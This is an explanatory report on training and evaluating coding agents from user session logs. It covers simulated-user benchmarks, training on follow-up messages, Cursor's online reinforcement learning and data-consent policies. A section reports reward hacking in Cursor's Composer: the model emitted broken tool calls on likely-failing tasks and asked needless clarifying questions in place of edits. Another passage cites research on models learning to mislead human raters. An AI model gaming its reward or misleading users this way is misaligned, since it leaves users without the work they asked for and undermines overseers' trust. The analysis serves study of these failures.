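Researchers can also use a log to test how a different agent would have handled the same work, but only if they can simulate the user. Resending the old messages does not work, because the user wrote them in response to what the first agent did. If a new agent subtracted refunds correctly from the start, "leave out refunds" would make no sense and might lead the agent to break a correct program.

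In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned recorded sessions into tasks with a simulated user. They started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and kept 109, 48 of them from SWE-chat. They kept only sessions with a codebase they could restore, a clear goal and a result they could check, and they left out sessions in which a person had written most of the final change.

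For each task, a language model receives an account of what the original user wanted and what had prompted each of their messages. The new agent gets the user's opening request and starts work. After each of its turns, the simulator reads a summary of what it did and chooses one of five actions:

- stay silent and let the agent continue, which is the default
- ask a question
- redirect the agent
- add a requirement
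- ask the agent to look at something outside the conversation

An AI judge scores the final code against a list of goals that is the same for every agent. Wu and colleagues also count how much correction each agent needed:

user correction = number of explicit corrections + 0.2 × number of hints

Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 63% of its runs and needing an average of 1.38 corrections. MiniMax-2.7 did worst, passing 40% and needing an average of 2.17 corrections. Models with higher pass rates tended to need fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). The original users' code passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a fault before fixing it, cannot appear in the code.

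*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) uses SWE-chat only to model how its simulated user behaves. Its 75 tasks come from three existing benchmarks that normally give the agent full instructions at the start. The simulated user is given those instructions but opens with a vague request, then reveals the rest one requirement at a time. It can search and read the agent's files but cannot run tests. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled it on SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers" in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, because these were the most common labels.

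| Agent | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

Both versions of a task used the same final tests, so the lower scores come from how the agent received the instructions. Many failures happened because the agent forgot an earlier requirement or made a technical mistake in code it had understood. About 12% of the failure labels were for a requirement that the simulator had never passed on to the agent.

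### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. Over 312 judgements, the participants picked the simulated user 46% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the messages were plausible, but not that the real user would have sent them. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested that in *SWE-WhatIf*. They took 89 recorded sessions, stopped before each of the user's replies and had several simulators write the next message. An AI judge then rated how similar each simulated message was to the real one, from 0 to 100. The SWE-Together simulator averaged 51.3, even though its instructions contained the user's later messages word for word. An adapted version of the SWE-INTERACT simulator scored 35.0.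 Kim and colleagues' own simulator, which works from a list of the user's aims and what triggered each one, scored 53.2.

Kim and colleagues also replayed every session with two versions of an agent. One repeated the actions that the real user had objected to, while the other avoided them. A realistic simulated user should be easier to satisfy when the agent avoids those actions. They scored each replay on how many goals the agent met and how many messages it needed. With their own simulator, the agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons. It won 55.6% with the SWE-Together simulator and 50.6% with the SWE-INTERACT one, but neither result was reliably different from chance.

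The simulators failed in different ways. The table shows the percentage of replays in which a language model identified each kind of error at least once.

| Error | SWE-Together | SWE-INTERACT (adapted) | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 96.1% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Asked for work the real user never requested | 44.9% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Asked for something too early | 12.9% | 53.4% | 33.1% |
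| Left out a request that still applied | 35.4% | 23.6% | 21.3% |

When an agent took a new approach, the SWE-Together simulator often had no suitable message and told it to go on. A benchmark with such a passive user may miss differences between agents that would matter to a real user. Kim and colleagues designed both the tests and the winning simulator, so another group should repeat the comparison. The SWE-INTERACT simulator was also at a disadvantage, because its designers had not tried to copy any particular person.

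Sixteen people who use coding agents then supplied their own sessions and read replies written by simulations of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said their simulation kept insisting on something they would have let go.

The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. In SWE-INTERACT, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's files several times as often and spread its requirements over more messages. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 75 tasks, but it is as large as many differences between competing models. *UserSWE* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, cites earlier research that found the simulator's assigned personality can substantially change results.

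None of these simulated users is much like the shop manager. The expert nitpicker in SWE-INTERACT objects to the exact names of functions. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) also simulates SWE-chat's "vague requester", which is closer because such users leave most decisions to the agent, but they are still developers with public projects. SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT give written instructions to existing models, whereas Baumann and colleagues suggested training simulators on SWE-chat's sessions. Training on those sessions would not add a user like the shop manager.

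### Turning a follow-up into a training signal

Kleine Buening and colleagues use conversations to change the model itself. A model can often improve an answer once it has seen the user's complaint, so they train it to give the better answer without needing the complaint.

The model first gives a probability for each token of its response y in the ordinary way, from the conversation x and the tokens before it. It then scores the same tokens again with the user's follow-up o added to the prompt, along with a note that this is a future message from the user which should guide the answer. It does not write a new response. The signal for token i is the difference between the two scores:

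Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers the probability of tokens that the follow-up makes less likely, where the signal is negative, and raises the probability of tokens that it makes more likely.

The formula follows from the aim of making the model behave as though it had already seen the follow-up. Let p(v) be the probability of a possible next token v without the follow-up, and q(v) its probability with the follow-up. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

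gap = Σ p(v) × (log p(v) − log q(v))

The sum covers every token that the model could write next. The part in brackets is the signal with its sign reversed, so the gap is minus the average signal. Training holds q fixed and adjusts p to reduce the gap. The slope of the gap is

∇gap = −Σ p(v) × A(v) × ∇log p(v)

Another term, Σ p(v) × ∇log p(v), is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. To reduce the gap, training therefore changes each token's log probability in the direction of its signal. Calculating this for every possible token would be slow, so Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the tokens that appear in y.

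Here is an invented example from the shop manager's session. The first program contained the line "add order.value to total", and the manager replied "leave out refunds". Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the first word of that line:

| Next token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 0.60 | 0.06 | log(0.06/0.60) ≈ −2.3 |
| "if" | 0.30 | 0.90 | log(0.90/0.30) ≈ +1.1 |
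| Any other | 0.10 | 0.04 | log(0.04/0.10) ≈ −0.9 |

The model had written "add", so training would make that word less likely in response to similar requests. The gap is 0.60 × 2.3 − 0.30 × 1.1 + 0.10 × 0.9, or about 1.1, and would fall to zero if the model learned to start with "if" 90% of the time.

The faulty revision, "if order.refunded is 0, add order.value to total", begins with "if". It skips partly refunded orders, which the manager never asked for. The second set of probabilities reflects the model's own interpretation of "leave out refunds", and training makes that interpretation more likely next time. If the model had interpreted the instruction correctly, "add" would have stayed likely and the negative signal would have fallen on the next word, where the program should subtract the refund.

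Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealized assumptions about users and models, the method increases the user's hidden reward, which is how much the user values each response. But users can reply only to what they have noticed, so a program with an undetected fault may seem as valuable as a correct one.

### What training on follow-ups achieved

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a collection of about 20,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. About 6,000 ended after a single answer, and the other 14,000 supplied about 50,000 follow-up messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues used these messages to train four small open models, so the models learned from comments on answers that other models had written. The researchers describe this as an approximation of their method, which would ideally use replies to the model's own answers.

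The training data included both code and everyday requests, such as writing emails. The only benchmark that tested programming was the "hard prompt" part of ArenaHard-v2, which combines it with mathematics.

| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Mathematics and programming (ArenaHard-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 → 83.2 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
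| Qwen3-8B | 83.9 → 85.0 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, basic version | 80.2 → 80.6 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, preference-trained version | 80.2 → 80.4 | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

All four models got better at following instructions and giving general answers, though most of the gains were small. The results for mathematics and programming were mixed, with Qwen3-8B gaining 1.5 points and Qwen3-4B losing 1.2. The researchers suggest that weaker models are less able to work out what a follow-up implies about their answer.

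The choice of conversations also affected the results. WildFeedback contains about 3% of a larger collection, WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. When Qwen3-8B learned from 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat, its score for mathematics and programming fell from 14.0 to 13.4, though its other main scores rose slightly.

As a check, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in WildFeedback without using the users' follow-up messages. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its score for mathematics and programming fell from 9.0 to 3.1. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The follow-ups were therefore useful, at least for identifying which parts of those answers the model should not copy.

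A separate experiment tested whether a model could adapt to one person, using a simulated user who preferred short, casual summaries and whose replies reflected that preference. An AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. This preference is much easier to learn than a business rule, because a reader can tell from any summary whether it is short and casual.

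### Rewriting only the faulty part

Scoring the model's own answer shows where it went wrong, but helps little if the model would never have written the right answer. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this weakness on mathematics problems. "Context distillation" means training a model to behave without some piece of information as it does when it has it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is one example, with the user's follow-up as the information.

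Hao and colleagues sorted problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts, then trained it with hints. On problems it already solved in most attempts, the model learned well from scoring its own answers. On problems it had failed all 128 times, it barely improved, although it did much better when given the hint. Training on whole answers written with the hint worked better for these problems. But the model then trains on text it would not have written itself, and may fail to recover when its own answer takes a different course.

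A second experiment used invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Models that scored their own answers learned the shortest ones first and the longest last. They had to produce the beginning of an answer before they could learn the rest. Models that trained on complete answers learned all four lengths quickly.

Localized context distillation combines the two approaches:

1. The model attempts a task and receives feedback.
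2. The same model, prompted with its attempt and the feedback, finds the part that went wrong and writes a hint about it.
3. With the hint, it rewrites only that part and keeps everything before it.
4. Training makes the model, without the hint, more likely to write the new part at that point.

In the shop manager's program, the model would keep the start of the loop and rewrite the line that adds up the orders. The rewrite supplies a replacement, whereas the −2.3 in the earlier example only discourages a wrong word. But if the model misread the complaint, it would be trained on an entire wrong line.

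For programming, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems from Codeforces, a competition site, and compared their method with five others. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved a problem.

| | Easier Codeforces problems | Medium | Harder | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| Scoring its own attempts (OPCD) | 27.2 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
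| Training on revised attempts (TRD, the best of the other methods) | 28.7 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 18.2 | 14.6 |
| Localized context distillation | 30.9 | 12.9 | 0.8 | 24.1 | 17.2 |

The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench, while the small model still solved almost none of the hardest Codeforces problems. With a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the method also did better than the other methods compared at repairing real software projects. Results were worse when the researchers picked the part to rewrite at random or had the model rewrite everything after the mistake.

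The feedback on the programming problems came from running the code and from official editorials, which explain how to solve each problem. The feedback on the software projects came from running commands and tests. None of it came from human users. An editorial contains far more information than a user correction such as "leave out refunds", and its author knows the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from detailed, accurate corrections, but it does not show how well a model would learn from the corrections in a session log.

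### Silence, changed minds and mistaken approval

The most common gap in a log is a missing reply from the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues drop any answer without a follow-up, which includes the last one in most conversations. In the shop manager's session, they could learn from the complaint about the first program. If the manager then closed the window, they would learn nothing from the second program, which the manager went on to use. SWE-WhatIf instead assumes that the user accepted anything they did not object to. Either choice can mislead, because a silent user may be satisfied, may have given up, or may be repairing the code by hand, as many of the developers in Ouatiti and colleagues' study did.

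Changing the subject can cause a similar problem. When the next message was unrelated to the last answer, the signal was usually close to zero, as it should be. Occasionally it was slightly positive, as though a new topic were evidence that the previous answer had been good enough. A manager who moved on to a staff rota without checking the sales total could therefore slightly reinforce the faulty program.

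Users also change their minds. If the manager had asked for a weekly total and then wrote "actually, show it by day", the first program would have been right when the agent wrote it. The new message would still make that program's tokens less likely, because the method compares two sets of probabilities and does not distinguish corrections from new requests. SWE-Together's judges do make this distinction, and a training method could use similar labels, though Baumann and colleagues' AI judges often disagreed with people about what counted as pushback.

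Kleine Buening and colleagues had a simulated user reverse its style preference after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. This is helpful if the person really has changed, but it also means one user's passing wish can undo what the model has learned. The researchers also warn that people could deliberately steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, and that the method cannot distinguish such messages from honest ones.

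Users can give wrong corrections in good faith. In Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment with TiCoder, half of the people who had to supply an answer to one problem wrote 3 when the right answer was 0. If someone sent "it should be 3" as a follow-up, the model would be prompted to use it as guidance, and a correct program could receive a negative signal. A strong model might recognize the mistake and keep its original probabilities. Running the program against trusted tests would be safer, but a user who had such tests would probably not have made the mistake.

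When users approve a program because they missed an error, the mistake is harder to correct because the log contains no sign of it. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 20 have a fault that users always notice, and 20 have a fault that they never notice. Users approve 80 of them. If training made the model write only programs like those 80, in the same proportions, the share of correct programs would rise from 60% to 75%, but the share with hidden faults would also rise, from 20% to 25%. Users would approve every program, so the log would no longer contain any complaints to learn from.

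These numbers are invented, but an older experiment found something similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn human approval and tested them on answering questions and writing programs. The models became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not answer correctly more often. The experiment used ratings rather than follow-up messages, and its models are now outdated, so it identifies a risk but does not show how common the problem is in current systems. The benchmarks that Kleine Buening and colleagues used could not detect this problem because they measure the quality of answers, not how often people miss errors in them.

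None of the training runs described here used only sessions from people who could not edit the code. WildFeedback contains messages but no edits, and the three-part records that Kleine Buening and colleagues extract from it do not show whether the user could program or later fixed the code elsewhere. Sessions from people who cannot edit might also give a weaker training signal. The beginners whom Geng and colleagues watched often sent complaints such as "it's still not working", and a model can learn from that message only if it can infer which part of the program was wrong.

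## Coding products that train on their users' sessions

Companies that make coding tools can gather far more feedback than the researchers in these experiments had, because customers produce it whenever they use the tools. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses customers' reactions to train two of its own models. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer powers a coding agent that handles whole requests. GitHub has also trained a model to suggest edits, but started with editing sessions that volunteers inside the company recorded.

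### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

Tab works while a programmer types. It predicts their next change and displays it, and they can press the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a reward.)

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate, simpler model that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor built the decision into Tab's reward instead. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

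0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours making a suggestion only when its odds are better than that. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

To raise the average reward, Cursor adjusts the model's weights in the direction given by

slope of average reward = average of (reward × ∇log p(suggestion | code))

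Here p(suggestion | code) is the probability the model gave its suggestion. The formula works only if the suggestions come from the current model. Suppose an update makes Tab delete comments in 20% of its suggestions, up from 1%, and programmers dislike this. Only 1% of suggestions from before the update would show the problem, so training on them would do little to correct it. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. The release and collection take one and a half to two hours.

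The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

GitHub's next-edit model does a similar job in Copilot. GitHub first trained it on the company's own pull requests, since a diff looks like a record of editing. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general model without this training. GitHub gives four reasons: pull requests show only the finished change, do not record the order of the edits, contain almost no cases where the right choice is to leave the code alone, and omit abandoned attempts. The lack of cases where code should be left alone might be expected to make a model suggest too many edits, so it does not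 by itself explain why this one often suggested nothing.

GitHub then collected recordings of volunteers editing code, and found that a small set of good recordings worked better than a larger, less carefully selected one. It later added reinforcement learning, with a large AI model grading the suggestions. GitHub used users' reactions to test the model rather than to reward it, trying promising versions on a small share of real requests before choosing one to release. The table compares each update in 2025 with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the changes in the first two, which assumes that the acceptance rate counts only suggestions that developers saw.

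| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that developers used more of the model's suggestions. Some users told GitHub that the model made suggestions too readily, while others wanted them sooner.

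### Composer's five-hour cycle

A request to an agent rarely ends with a single key press. The user may reply, change the code, undo it or simply leave. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but it is easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, as Kim and colleagues' tests of simulated users also suggest. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor adds training on real sessions:

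1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects sessions containing billions of tokens.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
5. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for regressions (things that the new version does worse).
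6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one users were responding to. Even then, the rewards are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of sessions to make progress. Training on older sessions could also make the model overcorrect. For example, if users of an earlier version liked shorter edits, the model could keep shortening its edits after users had begun to find them incomplete.

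Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or error ranges, so readers cannot tell how much of the change might be due to chance.

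Cursor doesn't give the starting rates either. If users had been dissatisfied after 20% of responses, for example, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that down to about 19.4%. The first two measures don't show whether the program was correct, and they may be close to what the training was designed to improve, because Composer's rewards also came from users' reactions.

Training still uses synthetic tasks (exercises created for training) alongside real sessions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes Composer 2's progress to more training on work that closely matches real use. The model's successor trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*.

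### Two ways around a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking in Composer, both caused by gaps in the reward rules.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions with which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so broken calls never earned a negative reward, while valid attempts at difficult tasks could. Training would therefore make valid attempts at such tasks less likely, which necessarily made other outputs more likely. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative.

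In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a question instead could not. Tab can also avoid a penalty by not acting, since showing nothing earns 0 under its simplified reward. That suits Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, but a Composer user who gets a question instead of an edit still doesn't have the change they asked for.

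With Tab's numbers, the model would make the edit whenever its chance of success was above 25%. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and that edits would have become far rarer without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. It has not published the new formula.

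Asking more questions is not always a fault, since agents in SWE-chat stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A good reward would encourage questions that resolve a real ambiguity and discourage those that only delay the work. To tell them apart, Cursor would need a way to judge whether the request was clear enough to act on.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work object, and each case becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, which hold users up, but much less so for an error nobody notices, such as the one in the shop manager's sales report.

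### Users who never edit

Most of these signals depend on a person who works with the code.

| Signal | From a programmer | From someone who never edits code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a suggested edit | A judgement on a few lines | None, because they never see the suggestion |
| A recording of live editing | The replacement they wanted, and the attempts they abandoned | None |
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | They may have read it and decided to keep it | They have not asked the agent to change it |
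| A follow-up message | A complaint, sometimes naming the faulty code | A complaint about something they could see |

Whether an edit persists is weak evidence of its quality if the user can't judge it. Suppose 60% of edits are correct. If programmers keep 95% of the correct edits and half of the wrong ones, about 74% of the edits they keep are correct. If users who can't read code keep everything, only 60% of the edits they keep are correct. A company that attracted more of these users would see more edits persist, and might conclude that its model had improved.

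Follow-up messages are still available as feedback, though they have the same weaknesses as any recorded complaint. They may become more informative as tasks get longer. Users usually respond within an hour when Composer suggests an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between messages. Users would then respond less often but judge a complete result, as the shop manager does. Their judgment of a finished program still wouldn't show which of the agent's many steps went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used written feedback on a particular turn and adjusted the model's probabilities only for that turn, which resembles the localized method that Hao and colleagues tested.

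Cursor also wants to adapt Composer to particular organizations and kinds of work by training it on their sessions. The maker of an app-building tool for non-programmers could do the same, but its model would probably improve most at what those customers can see.

### Who is included by default

In the second half of 2026, four companies' terms treated personal and business accounts differently. The table is based on announcements and help pages, including GitHub's policy update, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

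| Product | Training on personal accounts | How an individual can refuse | Training on business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, by default, since 24 April 2026 (Free, Pro and Pro+) | Opt out in the privacy settings | No (Business and Enterprise) |
| Cursor | Yes, when Privacy Mode is off | Turn on Privacy Mode | No, while Privacy Mode is on, as it is by default for teams |
| Claude, including Claude Code | Yes, unless the user declines (Free, Pro and Max) | Turn off "Help improve our AI models" | No (Claude for Work, Gov and Education) |
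| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, by default (Free, Plus and Pro) | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and check the separate Codex setting | No, by default (Business, Enterprise, Edu and the API) |

GitHub may collect the code that a user accepts or modifies, their prompts, the code around the cursor, file names and their ratings. It does not train on private repositories "at rest" (code that is only in storage). But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub may train on the code that Copilot processes there unless the user has opted out. Roboin Blog (2026), citing GitHub's FAQ, reports that GitHub excludes repositories belonging to paid organizations, even when someone opens them with a personal plan, as well as users who are members or outside collaborators of such an organization. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt, according to heise online's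 *Only with opt-out*.

Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and actions in the editor when Privacy Mode is off. Individuals can turn the mode on themselves, and a team's administrators can stop members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview*, part of a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same clauses in the version dated 3 September 2026.

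Anthropic keeps new or resumed chats and coding sessions for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. It does not use deleted conversations for future training. Before its policy changed in 2025, it trained on chats and coding sessions only if users had opted in (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

OpenAI has a separate setting for training on Codex's "full environments", and switching off training in ChatGPT doesn't change it. Codex otherwise follows the terms of the account the programmer signs in with, so sessions on a personal account may be used for training even if those on a work account aren't. Rating a ChatGPT answer with a thumbs up or down can also allow OpenAI to use the conversation despite an opt-out, according to C5N's *ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini*.

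On these services, opting out affects only future training. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* notes that companies can still use old chats and that Anthropic keeps whatever it has already trained on.

### Consent and confidential code

GitHub defends its policy by arguing that real sessions improve the models for everyone. It reports that training on Microsoft employees' sessions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. It also says that the policy follows industry practice and that people who opt out keep all of Copilot's AI features. The employee results are some evidence that such data are useful, but they do not settle whether a company should include people by default or ask for volunteers and accept that fewer would take part.

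Critics object that a user's failure to opt out is poor evidence of consent. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's change, one commenter wrote that anyone who missed the announcement would share data without knowing it. Another called the five-year retention period "nuts". The companies announced their changes and provided a way to refuse, but a user who never opens the settings may look the same as one who deliberately agreed.

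Consent is harder still when the code or data belongs to someone else. A freelancer who clicks "accept" may have no right to share a client's program, and a shop manager who pastes in last week's orders may include the names of customers who don't know. GitHub says it filters out passwords, access keys and personal information, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Such filters are less likely to recognize a confidential pricing rule or an unannounced product, because these look like ordinary code. Washington State University prohibits staff from using personal Copilot plans on institutional code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval, according to WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*.

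Companies can also change what a setting covers. In late October 2026, OpenAI told users of Daybreak Blue, a service for vetted cybersecurity specialists, that it would start training on their sessions on 29 November. This included personal accounts whose users had turned training off. To get access, individuals had had to turn on a security feature that automatically disabled training, so they had reason to think their sessions would not be used for it.

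OpenAI's stated purpose was to strengthen its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and sessions with real defenders could plausibly help. But those sessions may also contain clients' code and details of unpatched vulnerabilities. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, after protests, OpenAI promised these users a way to opt out but didn't explain how it would work. OpenAI can still use interactions flagged in a security check for security purposes. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, argues that the case shows a privacy setting offers little protection if the provider can override it for individual products.

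Users also have no easy way to check what a company has done with their data. Infobae reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge uploaded drafts on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, to Codex. Soon afterwards OpenAI presented its own proof and denied having trained on their drafts. The mathematicians cannot inspect the training data to confirm the denial, though the timing is not evidence that OpenAI used the drafts for training.

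Cursor's position has become more complicated since SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. The two companies now build Grok models together, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor launched Origin, a code-hosting service, in August 2026 and turned it on by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that employees had looked into a possible leak of confidential data to SpaceX, though the investigation alone does not establish that one occurred.

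If companies exclude business accounts to protect confidential work, and individuals with sensitive projects opt out, the sessions left for training will contain a larger share of personal projects and less of the private code that businesses depend on. GitHub can partly offset this with sessions from Microsoft's employees, and it plans to add sessions from its own employees.
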